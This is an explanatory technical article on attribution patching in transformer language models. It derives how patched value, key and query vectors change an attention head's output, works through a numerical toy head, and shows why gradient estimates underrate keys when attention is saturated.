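# Estimating how patched values, keys and queries change an attention head's output and a model's answer

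## Attention heads, activation patching and gradient estimates

Transformer language models combine information from different words of a prompt using attention heads. At each position in the text, a head takes in vectors from that position and earlier ones and outputs a weighted mixture of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a neural network's behaviour by what its components compute, need to find out which of these transfers a given answer depends on. They can test this directly by replacing one vector inside the model with the corresponding vector from a different prompt and seeing how the answer changes. A model contains too many vectors to test them all this way, so researchers estimate the result from gradients, a method called attribution patching.

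The usual purpose of patching is to find a circuit, which *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) defines as the smallest part of a model's computation that still performs a particular task. This section describes the relevant parts of a transformer, the exact replacement experiment, the gradient estimate, and where the standard estimate fails to cover attention.

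### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A transformer splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Tokens are numbered by position. One of Haklay and colleagues' test sentences is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is a standard test case in interpretability research, splits the sentence into 14 tokens. "Mary" is at position 2, "John" at positions 4 and 10, and the final "to" at position 14.

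The model keeps a vector for each position, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. The vector starts as an embedding, which represents the token alone, and each layer adds to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description of a transformer as a set of components that all read from and write to this stream. The components are attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP takes the vector at one position and adds its result at the same position. Only attention heads bring in information from other positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely continuation.

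Every component adds its output to the stream, so the input to a component at a given position is the sum of the embedding and all earlier components' outputs at that position. A normalisation step rescales this sum before the component uses it. The gradient estimate for links between components depends on this sum.

### One attention head

Write x_t for the vector that a head reads at position t. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices and so obtains a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t, each 64 numbers long in GPT-2 small. To compute its output at a destination position t, the head first scores each position j from 1 up to t:

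s_tj = q_t·k_j / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the dot product is large when the query at t and the key at j point in similar directions. The restriction to j ≤ t is what makes the head causal, since nothing flows backwards from later tokens. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

a_tj = exp(s_tj) / Σ_i exp(s_ti), with i running from 1 to t

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Last, the head mixes the values in these proportions and applies an output matrix W_O, which brings the 64 numbers back to the width of the residual stream:

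z_t = W_O Σ_j a_tj v_j, with j running from 1 to t

The model adds z_t to the stream at position t. The label t' denotes a single source position, and a_tt' is the share of the head's attention at t that goes to t'.

Queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, and values determine what information it takes from them. The query q_t affects the head's output only at position t, whereas a key or value at t' is used to compute the output at t' and at every later position.

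The Mary sentence shows why both halves matter. GPT-2 small has several "name mover" heads, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes as combining two pieces of information: their query at the end of the sentence reflects which name has occurred twice, and their keys at earlier positions reflect which names are there. Such a head at position 14 puts much of its weight on position 2, and the value v_2 carries information about "Mary" to position 14. Haklay and colleagues warn against relying on attention weights alone to explain the answer, because it is unclear whether a strong weight indicates a causal connection to it. A head can attend heavily to a token whose value does not affect the choice between Mary and John.

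### Patching a vector from a second prompt

Causal evidence comes from an intervention, which needs a second prompt. For the Mary sentence, Haklay and colleagues keep the sentence frame and put in three new names. In one example, Dan and David go to the store and Sarah gives the drink. The model's pass on the original prompt is the clean run, and its pass on the altered prompt is the corrupted run. The two prompts match position by position, so each vector in one run has a counterpart in the other. The prompts use different names, and only the original repeats a name.

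A metric M reduces the behaviour to one number, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" at the final position. Nanda explains that taking the difference cancels the effects of mechanisms that raise both names equally, such as those that register that the text is English or that a name should come next. The matching sentence frame also helps exclude mechanisms that behave the same on both prompts. They produce the same vectors in both runs, so swapping those vectors changes nothing. Some noise remains, including a fixed bias in GPT-2 small that Nanda notes favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, in a task where the whole difference is about 3. Averaging over prompts with the two names exchanged removes this bias.

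Activation patching then goes as follows. Run the model on both prompts and save the internal vectors. Run it again on the clean prompt, but at the moment when it has computed one chosen vector, overwrite that vector with the saved one from the corrupted run. Let the rest of the model compute onward from there and read off M. The indirect effect of the vector is

M(patched) − M(clean)

The term "indirect effect" comes from causal mediation analysis, where it means the part of a cause's influence that passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the change of names in the prompt, and the intermediate variable is the vector. If M is 3.0 on the clean run and 1.2 after the patch, the indirect effect is −1.8, which means the clean vector was pushing the model toward the right answer. A positive effect would mean the clean vector was pushing the model away from that answer.

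Patching can also go in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, which tests something different. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, call this denoising, and they call patching from the corrupted run into the clean one noising. Nanda explains the difference with two logical cases. If either of two heads alone is enough to produce the answer, overwriting one in the clean run doesn't change the answer, but copying one into the corrupted run restores it. If the model needs both heads, overwriting either one in the clean run destroys the answer, and copying only one into the corrupted run doesn't restore it. Haklay and colleagues use noising, and all effects from here on are of that kind. A small effect may therefore mean that the vector matters but has a substitute.

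### The cost of exact patching

Every patch requires its own forward pass, a complete run of the model from the prompt to the logits. *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of links between components in GPT-2 small at around 10,000, so patching each one is slow but possible. The number is much higher when each position has its own copy of every component. For the Mary task, Haklay and colleagues report an average of about 593,000 links per prompt in GPT-2 small and about 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters. They search for circuits on 500 prompts, so exact patching would take nearly 300 million forward passes in GPT-2 small. Patching single neurons would take even more. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens.

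### Attribution patching

The way out is to stop rerunning the model and to ask how steeply M responds to each vector. Let a be the clean value of some vector and a* its corrupted value. Let m(y) be the metric when the model runs on the clean prompt with that vector set to y and everything upstream left alone. Then m(a) is M(clean) and m(a*) is M(patched). A Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

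m(a*) = m(a) + (a* − a)·∇m(a) + ½ (a* − a)·H(a* − a) + …

where ∇m(a) is the gradient, the list of slopes of M in each coordinate of the vector, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps the first-order term and drops the rest:

M(patched) − M(clean) ≈ (a* − a)·∇m(a)

Suppose the clean vector is (1.0, 0.5), the corrupted one is (0.6, 1.5) and the gradient is (2.0, −0.3). The difference is then (−0.4, 1.0), and the estimate is −0.8 − 0.3 = −1.1. The estimate is exact if M is linear in the vector, but it can be far off where the dependence curves or flattens out, as it does in a softmax.

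The method saves computation because a single backward pass gives all the gradients it needs. One forward pass on the clean prompt gives every a, and one on the corrupted prompt gives every a*. The backward pass then starts from M and applies the chain rule back through the clean run to compute the gradient with respect to every intermediate vector. Neural networks are trained with the same algorithm, but here we keep the gradients for the model's activations instead of those for its parameters. Each score then takes one subtraction and one dot product. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies the formula with the log-probability of the correct answer as its metric and notes that the calculation takes one line of code.

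Nanda calculates the speed-up for GPT-2 XL, which is larger than GPT-2 small and has 48 layers and 1,200 heads. On a 100-token prompt, patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, a speed-up of about 30,000 times. Nanda adds that a more efficient search, which first patched whole layers and then split up only those that mattered, would reduce this speed-up.

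These scores are also additive, so a head's score over all positions is the sum of its scores at each position, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. This holds only for vectors that do not feed into one another. A head in layer 8 depends partly on the output of a head in layer 7, so adding their scores would count some of the same influence twice.

The choice of M matters more than it does for exact patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the method fails with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. The divergence has its minimum, zero, on the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and every component scores zero. A logit difference has no such minimum at the clean run.

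Nanda developed the technique in an unfinished project at Anthropic, shared credit with the team there, and published it as a way to generate hypotheses that researchers would then check more rigorously. That first version patches clean vectors into the corrupted run and takes the gradient from the corrupted run. Kramár and colleagues, who took the gradient from the clean run instead, also credit papers from 2016 and 2017 with suggesting the technique. In a paper first circulated in 2023, Syed, Rager and Conmy turned it into a procedure for finding circuits, which scores every link in the model and keeps those with the largest absolute scores. They compared this procedure with ACDC, an earlier algorithm that removes links one at a time by exact patching, and judged both against circuits that other researchers had already found for three tasks. The gradient scores recovered those circuits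 better on two of the tasks, and ACDC did better on the third, completing Python docstrings.

### Scoring the link between two components

The formula for links differs slightly from the one for components. When a patch replaces the output of a component u, every later component that reads the stream receives the changed vector. Patching a link, or edge, from u to one later component v changes only what v receives from u, while all other readers still receive u's clean output.

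The additive residual stream makes this easy to estimate. Let z_u be the clean output of u and z_u* its corrupted output. The input of v is a sum in which z_u is one term, so replacing that term moves the whole input by exactly z_u* − z_u. The first-order effect on M is therefore

(z_u* − z_u)·∇_v M

where ∇_v M is the gradient of M with respect to the input of v. This is edge attribution patching, or EAP. The gradient belongs to the receiving end of the link. Syed and colleagues show in an appendix why that suffices: in a sum, a small change in any one term has the same effect on M as an equal change in the total. All the links that end at v can share one gradient, and the ordinary backward pass already provides the means to compute it. The edge scores agree with the component scores as well. Adding the scores of all the links that leave u gives back the first-order score of u itself, because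 the later readers between them account for every route by which its output can reach M.

An attention head has separate inputs for its query, key and value, so an upstream component has three links to it. On the Mary task in GPT-2 small, the links that Syed and colleagues attribute to name mover heads have an average score of −0.09, which means that corrupting them lowers the preference for the right name. The average is +0.31 for the links of "negative name movers", heads that push against the right name, so corrupting those links raises the preference.

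### Why the formula covers only one position

EAP requires the output of u to be one of the terms that make up the input of v. This is true for any earlier component u and later component v at the same position, but never for components at different positions. Haklay and colleagues therefore state that the formula holds only when u and v are at the same position.

EAP can score links within a position, but not the step inside an attention head that moves information from one position to another. For the name "Mary", an MLP in an early layer adds information about the name to the stream at position 2, and a name mover head in a later layer computes its key k_2 and value v_2 from that stream. EAP can score both links because the MLP's output and the head's key and value inputs are all at position 2. It can also score the link from the head's output z_14 to the logits, since both are at position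 14. For the step from position 2 to position 14, the formula has no difference z_u* − z_u to use, because no vector at position 14 contains the stream at position 2 as a term. The value v_2 reaches position 14 only after multiplication by an attention weight and by W_O. The key k_2 enters through a dot product, which is exponentiated and divided by a sum over all 14 positions.

In practice, EAP gives each link into a head one score that does not distinguish between token positions. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) describes a current variant that takes the dot product at each token position and sums over positions. Even before that sum, the gradient with respect to v_2 adds together, by the chain rule, the effects that v_2 has through the head's output at each position from 2 to 14. A large score shows that the value at "Mary" matters, but not whether the head used it at the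 second "John" or at the final "to".

The sum over positions can also distort the ranking of links. If a link helps the right answer at one position and hurts it at another, the two scores cancel and the link looks unimportant. To measure how often this happens on the Mary task in GPT-2 small, Haklay and colleagues ranked links once with signed sums over positions and once with absolute values. The two lists of the top 1% of links differed in 17.1% of their members, compared with 3.9% when they used one method and varied only the sample of prompts. The opposite error occurs when a link with a slight effect at many positions ranks above a link with a large effect at one.

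Nanda had already suggested giving each head a separate query, key and value node for every pair of source and destination, while noting that this is more trouble to code. Haklay and colleagues implement the idea. They treat a head at 14 positions as 14 nodes and connect earlier nodes to later ones with attention edges, which run through a value, key or query. Scoring such an edge requires replacing z_u* − z_u with the change in the head's output at the destination when only one of those vectors comes from the corrupted run.

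## Attention edges and the effect of patching a value vector

Haklay and colleagues represent the step from one token position to another as an edge in a graph of the model's computation, so that they can score it. The graph's nodes are embeddings, attention heads, MLPs and logits, with a separate node for each component at every token position. Some edges connect different components at the same position. Others, called attention edges, connect a head at one position to the same head at another.

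### Edges within a position and edges across positions

An edge within a position is the ordinary EAP link, and an earlier component has three of these to each later head.

An attention edge runs from a head at the source position t' to the same head at the destination position t. Each pair of positions has three such edges, which go through the value v_t' (the v edge), the key k_t' (the k edge) and the query q_t (the q edge). The value and key come from the source, and the head compares that key with the query at the destination. The equations in Haklay et al. allow only links between copies of the same head, which agrees with how attention works, since a head mixes only its own values. Their overview of the graph could suggest links between different heads, because it describes each head as connected to "all attention heads" at later positions.

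Information travels from a component at t' to the head's output at t along two edges, one of each kind. For the MLP at "Mary" and the name mover head at the final "to", the first edge runs from the MLP to the head's value input at position 2. The second is the head's v edge from position 2 to position 14. We need both edges to specify which component put the name at position 2 and which later position uses the value.

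This path passes through the head's node at position 2 because the node stands for everything the head computes there, including the key and value, which the head uses again at later positions. The vector z_2 that the head adds to the stream at position 2 plays no part in this path.

Scoring each position separately does not alone provide paths between positions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recomputes its scores for five models, giving each edge a separate score at each token position, to see how the edge's effect spreads along the sequence. Its graph still lacks edges from one position to another, and it leaves position-aware discovery in Haklay and colleagues' sense to future work.

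*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses "attention edge" in a second sense, to mean one pair of a key position and a query position within one head. Haklay and colleagues divide each such pair into three edges, so edge counts from the two papers are not directly comparable. With 14 tokens, a head has 105 pairs, counting those of a position with itself, which gives 105 edges under Draye and Lei's definition and 315 under Haklay's.

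### How many edges there are

Haklay and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a head has attention edges to itself at the same position. In their equations, t' can be any position up to and including t, but their overview describes edges to "subsequent token positions", which would exclude t' = t. Heads can attend to their own position, and the weight a_tt enters the output like any other, so the formula for the value patch also applies when t' = t. The graph could omit these edges, however, because an edge within position t already leads from an earlier component to the node whose output is z_t.

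The size of the graph suggests that they counted them. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Under Haklay and colleagues' definitions this gives 32,491 edges within each position. The model's 144 heads have three attention edges each for every pair of positions, or 432 per pair. If t' = t counts, a prompt of T tokens has T(T + 1)/2 pairs, and the whole graph has

32,491 T + 216 T(T + 1)

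edges. One of the tasks, Greater-Than, asks the model to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. These prompts have 12 tokens, for which the formula gives 423,588 edges. Leaving out the pairs with t' = t would give 418,404. Haklay and colleagues' table misprints the total as "423,59.0", but its digits fit the larger count.

On the Mary task, GPT-2 small's graph has an average of about 593,000 edges, which corresponds to prompts of a little over 16 tokens. The graph for Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, has 25.7 million. Both figures are for prompts in which the right name comes first, and the graphs are slightly smaller when the wrong name comes first. On WinoBias, a test of gender bias with longer prompts, Llama-3-8B's graph has about 33 million edges.

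Attention edges make up a small part of these totals. The Mary sentence has 500,234 edges in GPT-2 small, of which 45,360 (about 9%) are attention edges. In Llama-3-8B the share is below 2% at this length, because the number of edges within a position rises steeply as a model gains layers and heads. The share rises with prompt length, because attention edges grow quadratically with the number of tokens while edges within positions grow linearly. Attention edges outnumber the others from 150 tokens onwards in GPT-2 small and from roughly 1,040 in Llama-3-8B.

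### Patching for one destination or for all of them

A head uses the same value vector at many destinations, so ordinary activation patching of v_2 on the Mary sentence can change all 13 outputs from z_2 to z_14. Patching the v edge from position 2 to position 14 changes only z_14, because the head uses the corrupted v_2 in the sum for position 14 and the clean v_2 in the sums for positions 2 to 13.

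To carry out this narrower patch exactly, a researcher has to recompute z_14 with the corrupted v_2, replace the clean z_14 with the result, and let the later layers continue from there. Overwriting v_2 itself would not produce the same patch.

Patching a value vector for every destination can give a different result from patching a single edge. Suppose the head copies the name from "Mary", at position 2, to both the second "John", at position 10, and the final "to", at position 14, but the later layers use only the copy at "to". Overwriting v_2 for every destination lowers the preference for "Mary", and so does patching the edge from 2 to 14, but patching the edge from 2 to 10 has no effect.

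The exact effects of patching a value for one destination at a time need not add up to the effect of patching it for all destinations. If the later layers can take the name from either position 10 or position 14, patching one edge leaves the other copy intact and the answer unchanged, while patching the value for all destinations removes both copies. For v_14 the two kinds of patch are the same, because position 14 is the last in the prompt and therefore the value's only destination.

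### The value patch

Suppose we patch the v edge from t' to t. All queries and keys keep their clean values. The head computes its attention weights from queries and keys alone, so every weight a_tj also stays as it was. One term of the weighted sum changes:

z_t* = W_O (a_tt' v_t'* + Σ_j a_tj v_j), with j running over the positions from 1 to t other than t'

Subtracting the clean output removes everything the two sums have in common:

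z_t* − z_t = a_tt' W_O (v_t'* − v_t')

The head's output therefore moves by the change in the value, multiplied by W_O and scaled by the attention weight. Write g_t for the gradient of M with respect to z_t. The score of the edge is

a_tt' · [W_O (v_t'* − v_t')] · g_t

The weight in this formula comes from the clean run, even if the head attends to different positions in the corrupted run. The value patch therefore isolates one possible difference between the runs, in which the head keeps its clean-run attention but takes different information from one position.

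The plain gradient estimate equals the score above. By the chain rule, the gradient of M with respect to v_t', counting only the route through z_t, is a_tt' W_Oᵀ g_t, and its dot product with v_t'* − v_t' is that score. The two agree because the head's output is linear in its values when the attention weights are fixed, so a linear approximation of the head is exact. Recomputing the head's output exactly changes the estimate only for keys and queries, because patching them changes the attention weights through the softmax.

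For a value edge, then, all of the approximation error comes from the computation after the head. The next normalisation step, the later heads and the MLPs can respond differently to large and small changes in z_t, but g_t is only the slope at the clean output.

The calculation requires no runs of the model beyond the two forward passes and one backward pass of attribution patching. For every pair of positions, the program takes the dot product of the projected value change at t' with the gradient at t and multiplies it by the attention weight. This gives 105 value scores for one head on the Mary sentence.

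Adding up the scores of all v edges that leave t' gives the ordinary attribution patching score of v_t'. The sum counts nothing twice, because a head computes its outputs at different positions in parallel within the same layer, and these outputs do not feed into one another. The v edge scores therefore split the attribution patching score by destination.

Some methods consider only this route through a head. Draye and colleagues score how strongly one feature, a direction in the model's activations with an interpretable meaning, affects another in a later layer. They hold all nonlinear steps, including the softmax, fixed as they were during the run. This makes the attention weights constant, so one position can influence another only through value vectors. To explain why a head attended where it did, they have to trace effects on its keys and queries separately.

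### An example head

A small head with fixed numbers makes the calculation concrete. It has three positions, and its vectors have two coordinates. The destination is position 3. To keep the arithmetic short, the scores already include the division by √d, and W_O is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The head's query at position 3 is q_3 = (1, 0), and its keys and values are:

| Position | Key | Value |
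|---|---|---|
| 1 | (ln 2, ln 2) | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (0, ln 2) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (0, ln 2) | (0, 0) |

The query picks out the first coordinate of each key, so the scores are ln 2, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 4, and the attention weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The output is

z_3 = 0.5 · (4, 0) + 0.25 · (0, 2) + 0.25 · (0, 0) = (2, 0.5)

Let the gradient of M with respect to z_3 be (1, −1). Increasing the first coordinate of the output then favours the right answer, and increasing the second favours the wrong one.

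Suppose the corrupted run's value at position 1 is (0, 0). Patching it in changes the value by (−4, 0) and the head's output by half of that, (−2, 0). The dot product of the output change and the gradient with respect to the output is −2, so we estimate that patching this edge lowers M by 2. The plain gradient estimate is the same, since the gradient with respect to v_1 is 0.5 · (1, −1) = (0.5, −0.5), and its dot product with (−4, 0) is also −2.

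If the corrupted value is (5, 1) instead, the value changes by (1, 1) and the output by (0.5, 0.5). This raises the support for the right and the wrong answer equally, so the score is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The table also includes one patch at each of the other two positions.

| Patch | Attention weight | Change in z_3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_1 from (4, 0) to (0, 0) | 0.5 | (−2, 0) | −2 |
| v_1 from (4, 0) to (5, 1) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
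| v_2 from (0, 2) to (0, 10) | 0.25 | (0, 2) | −2 |
| v_3 from (0, 0) to (4, 0) | 0.25 | (1, 0) | +1 |

All four scores are for destination 3 only. Overwriting v_1 for every destination would also change the head's output at other positions. At position 1 the head can attend only to position 1, so its weight there is 1 and z_1 equals v_1. Replacing v_1 with (0, 0) would therefore move z_1 from (4, 0) to (0, 0), a larger change than the one at position 3. This could affect M only if later layers use the head's output at position 1.

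### Attention weight as a measure of effect

Before automatic methods, researchers often worked out circuits by looking at attention patterns. If a head at one position attended strongly to another position, they treated the two as connected. Haklay and colleagues doubt that a strong attention weight is evidence of a causal link, and they object that the procedure doesn't scale and leaves room for human bias.

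The size of the value score cannot exceed the attention weight times the length of the projected value change times the length of the gradient. A weight of zero therefore rules out any causal effect through the value, but a large weight does not establish one. In the example head, position 1 receives half of the attention, yet the score of its v edge is −2 with one replacement and 0 with another. Position 2 receives half as much attention as position 1, but the score of its v edge can also reach −2. A weight near zero rules out an effect through the value, but patching the key could still have an effect, because a different key at the same position might attract the head's attention.

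In an ordinary softmax no weight is exactly zero, so no v edge can be skipped for having zero weight. Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 further with gates that switch individual key–query pairs off completely. On average only 0.22% of the pairs in a head remained active, while the model's prediction loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. A pair that is off has an attribution score of exactly zero, and skipping such pairs cut the time to compute one graph of feature effects from several hours to several minutes. This shortcut works only for pairs with zero weight and provides no way to rank the rest.

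Attention sinks are the clearest cases of high weight with little effect. They are tokens, typically the first in the prompt, that receive a large share of a head's attention regardless of their meaning. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) finds that the value vector at a sink is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical value vector in the same head. The product of a large weight and a short vector can be very small. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that only sinks with both high attention and a large value vector have much influence on later computation.

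In models that process both images and text, two heads can have similar attention patterns but very different outputs. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured how much the sinks among the image tokens contribute to a head's output in the layer where the pattern is strongest. In models whose layers can all attend to the whole input, these sinks took between 29% and 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output's length. Removing their contribution hardly changed the output's direction. In the Gemma-4 layers that can attend only to a window of nearby tokens, the image sinks have values of ordinary size, and the same attention pattern contributes meaningfully to the output.

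Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured how far attention weights in general reflect what a token adds to the output. They define a token's contribution as

c_tj = a_tj · (‖W_O v_j‖ / ‖o_t‖) · cos(o_t, W_O v_j)

where o_t is the output, the bars denote length, and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The contributions add up to 1, and a negative one means that the token works against the direction of the output. For o_t they can take the output of one head or of the whole attention layer. In the example head the contributions are 0.94, 0.06 and 0, although positions 2 and 3 have equal attention weights.

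In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone explained 5.5% of the variation in contributions to a layer's output. It explained 7.9% for the first token, which is the attention sink, and 44.9% for all other tokens. Multiplying the weight by the cosine raised the 44.9% to 83.4%. Attention weight is therefore informative for tokens other than the sink, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and much of that is due to the direction of the value vector.

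These percentages concern the output of an attention layer, but Cunningham and Muça Cirone also tested the effect on predictions. They ranked tokens by attention weight, by contribution and by two measures in between, then set the projected values of the top-ranked tokens to zero in every layer. This patches each value for all destinations at once, with a zero vector as the replacement. In four models with seven to eight billion parameters, removing the tokens with the largest contributions damaged the predictions most, and removing those with the largest attention weights damaged them least. The main comparison leaves out the sinks because deleting them harms the model so much that it would distort the results for measures that rank them highly.

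A position's contribution to the output can differ from its effect on a chosen metric. In the example head, position 2 supplies only 6% of the output, but setting its value vector to zero changes z_3 by (0, −0.5) and raises M by 0.5, a quarter the size of the effect of removing v_1. The gradient in the value score relates changes in the output to the metric, which attention weights and contributions do not.

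The sinks show that a short value vector can matter too. As Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens, the model's predictions became steadily worse. They attribute this to the sink's value pointing slightly away from the values of other tokens, so that it cancels part of what the head picks up from many tokens with small weights.

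A value patch on the Mary sentence cannot detect this role. Both prompts begin with "When", and in a causal model the vectors at position 1 depend only on that token, so they are identical in the clean and corrupted runs. This makes v_1* − v_1 zero, and every v edge from position 1 therefore scores zero, however much attention the token receives. A zero score means that the value at position 1 does not carry the difference between the two sets of names, but the head may still need that value to produce its normal output on either prompt.

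## The effect of patching a key vector

Patching a key changes the head's attention weights but not its values. The effect of a key patch is harder to calculate than that of a value patch because changing one attention score changes the weights at every position the head reads. Recomputing the head's output can therefore give a very different estimate of the patch's effect than the plain gradient does.

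### From a new key to a new output

Suppose we patch the k edge from t' to t. The query q_t, the values and all other keys keep their clean values, so only one score at position t changes. It moves by

δ = q_t·(k_t'* − k_t') / √d

A large change in the key need not produce a large δ. If the change is perpendicular to the query, the score stays the same. Each destination also has its own query, so the same replacement key can raise the score at position 10 and lower it at position 14.

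The softmax then turns the scores into new weights. Write a for the clean weight a_tt'. The patch multiplies the exponential of the score at t' by e^δ. That exponential made up a share a of the softmax's denominator, so the patch multiplies the denominator by

D = 1 − a + a e^δ = 1 + a(e^δ − 1)

The new weight at t' is a* = a e^δ / D. Every other weight a_tj becomes a_tj / D, so the other weights keep their ratios to one another.

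For the output, write o_t for the weighted mean of the values before the output matrix, so that z_t = W_O o_t. With the new weights this mean is

o_t* = (o_t + a(e^δ − 1) v_t') / D

and subtracting the clean mean gives a closed form for the change:

o_t* − o_t = [a(e^δ − 1) / (1 + a(e^δ − 1))] · (v_t' − o_t)

Multiplying this by W_O and taking the dot product with the gradient g_t gives the score of the edge. The replacement key affects the output only through the number δ. A positive δ moves the output toward v_t' and a negative one moves it away, always along the line through o_t and v_t'. If v_t' equals o_t, no replacement key has any effect. This is always the case for the k edge from position 1 to itself, because the head has only one position to attend to.

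The same change can be written in terms of the new weight. Let r be the weighted mean of the values at all positions other than t'. Then

o_t* − o_t = (a* − a)(v_t' − r)

so the head exchanges some of the value at t' for the average of everything else it attends to, or the reverse. The weight a* lies between 0 and 1, which limits how far any key patch can move the output. Taking the ratio of a* to 1 − a* also shows that

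ln(a* / (1 − a*)) = ln(a / (1 − a)) + δ

This makes the weight a* a sigmoid function of δ, steepest where a* is one half and nearly flat where a* is close to 0 or 1.

### The plain gradient estimate

The plain gradient estimate replaces this curve with its tangent at the clean weight. By the chain rule, the slope of M with respect to the score at t', counting only the route through z_t, is

a [W_O (v_t' − o_t)]·g_t

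*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives an expression of the same form for the slope of the training loss, namely the attention weight times the difference between one position's contribution and the attention-weighted average contribution. Multiplying the slope by δ gives the estimate for the edge, which amounts to replacing the closed form with

o_t* − o_t ≈ aδ(v_t' − o_t)

To see when the two versions agree, expand the fraction in the closed form for small δ:

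a(e^δ − 1) / (1 + a(e^δ − 1)) = aδ [1 + (½ − a)δ + …]

The two scores agree when δ is close to zero. They agree over a wider range of δ when a is near one half, because the first correction term is zero at one half. They also agree when W_O(v_t' − o_t) is orthogonal to g_t, since both are then zero.

The direction of the error depends on where the patch moves the weight. If the patch moves the weight from near 0 or 1 toward one half, it crosses a part of the curve that is steeper than the tangent, so the plain estimate is too small. A patch that moves the weight further toward 0 or 1 has less effect than the tangent suggests. For very large δ the plain estimate is always too large, because it grows without limit while the weight stays between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5 and δ = 10, the tangent gives a rise of 2.5, but the weight can rise by at most 0.5.

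### The key patch in the example head

In the example head, the query at position 3 is (1, 0) and the clean key at position 1 is (ln 2, ln 2), which gives that position half of the attention. If the corrupted key is (0, ln 2), patching it in lowers the attention score at position 1 from ln 2 to 0, so δ = −ln 2 ≈ −0.693. All three attention scores are then 0, so each weight is 1/3. The head's output moves from (2, 0.5) to (1.333, 0.667), a change of (−0.667, 0.167). With the gradient (1, −1), the recomputed score is −0.667 − 0.167 = −0.833.

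The closed form gives the same result. Here a(e^δ − 1) = 0.5 · (0.5 − 1) = −0.25, so the fraction is −0.25/0.75 = −1/3. The difference v_1 − o_3 is (2, −0.5), and its dot product with the gradient is 2.5. Multiplying the two gives −0.833. The plain gradient estimate is 0.5 · (−0.693) · 2.5 = −0.866, which is off by only 4% even though the patch cuts the attention on the position by a third.

Now let the clean key at position 1 be (ln 98, ln 2). The exponentials of the scores are 98, 1 and 1, so the weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and the output is (3.92, 0.02). Patching in the same corrupted key makes all three weights 1/3 and the output (1.333, 0.667). The output changes by (−2.587, 0.647), and the recomputed score is −3.233.

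For the plain estimate, δ is now −ln 98 ≈ −4.585, but v_1 − o_3 has shrunk to (0.08, −0.02), whose dot product with the gradient is 0.10. The estimate is therefore 0.98 · (−4.585) · 0.10 = −0.449, about a seventh of the recomputed score.

The estimate can fail in the same way when the patched key is at a position that receives little attention. Suppose position 1 keeps its clean key, (ln 98, ln 2), and the key at position 2 is patched from (0, ln 2) to (ln 98, ln 2). Position 2 had an attention weight of 0.01 before the patch. The two positions now have equal scores, so each receives just under half of the attention. The recomputed score is −2.905, but the plain estimate is −0.271.

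| Patch | Clean weight | New weight | Recomputed score | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k_1 from (ln 2, ln 2) to (0, ln 2) | 0.5 | 0.333 | −0.833 | −0.866 |
| k_1 from (ln 98, ln 2) to (0, ln 2) | 0.98 | 0.333 | −3.233 | −0.449 |
| k_2 from (0, ln 2) to (ln 98, ln 2), with k_1 = (ln 98, ln 2) | 0.01 | 0.497 | −2.905 | −0.271 |

The plain estimate gets both the sizes and the order of the effects wrong, giving the largest score to the patch with the smallest recomputed effect. A circuit search that keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores could then discard the two more important edges.

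### Why saturated attention hides important keys

Attention is saturated when the weights are so near 0 or 1 that small changes in the scores barely change them. The slope of a weight with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), which is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5, about 0.02 at 0.98 and about 0.001 at 0.999. A patch that undoes the saturation needs a larger score change δ, though δ grows only logarithmically. Reducing a weight from 0.999 to 0.5 takes a δ of about −6.9. For that change, the tangent approximation predicts a fall of 0.007, but the actual fall is 0.499, about 72 times as large.

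The gradient measures the effect of a head attending slightly less to a position. When a head puts 98% of its attention on "Mary", slightly lowering the attention score for "Mary" leaves nearly all of the attention there. Patching in a key from another prompt may lower the score much more, so that "Mary" loses most of the attention. The more attention a head puts on a position, the less the plain gradient reflects the importance of that position's key.

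The same flat region of the softmax also slows down transformer training. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) shows that when one attention score dominates, the derivative of every attention weight with respect to every score approaches zero, and it proposes a modified softmax that keeps the gradients larger. In attribution patching, these small derivatives produce low attribution scores for keys and queries that may have large effects.

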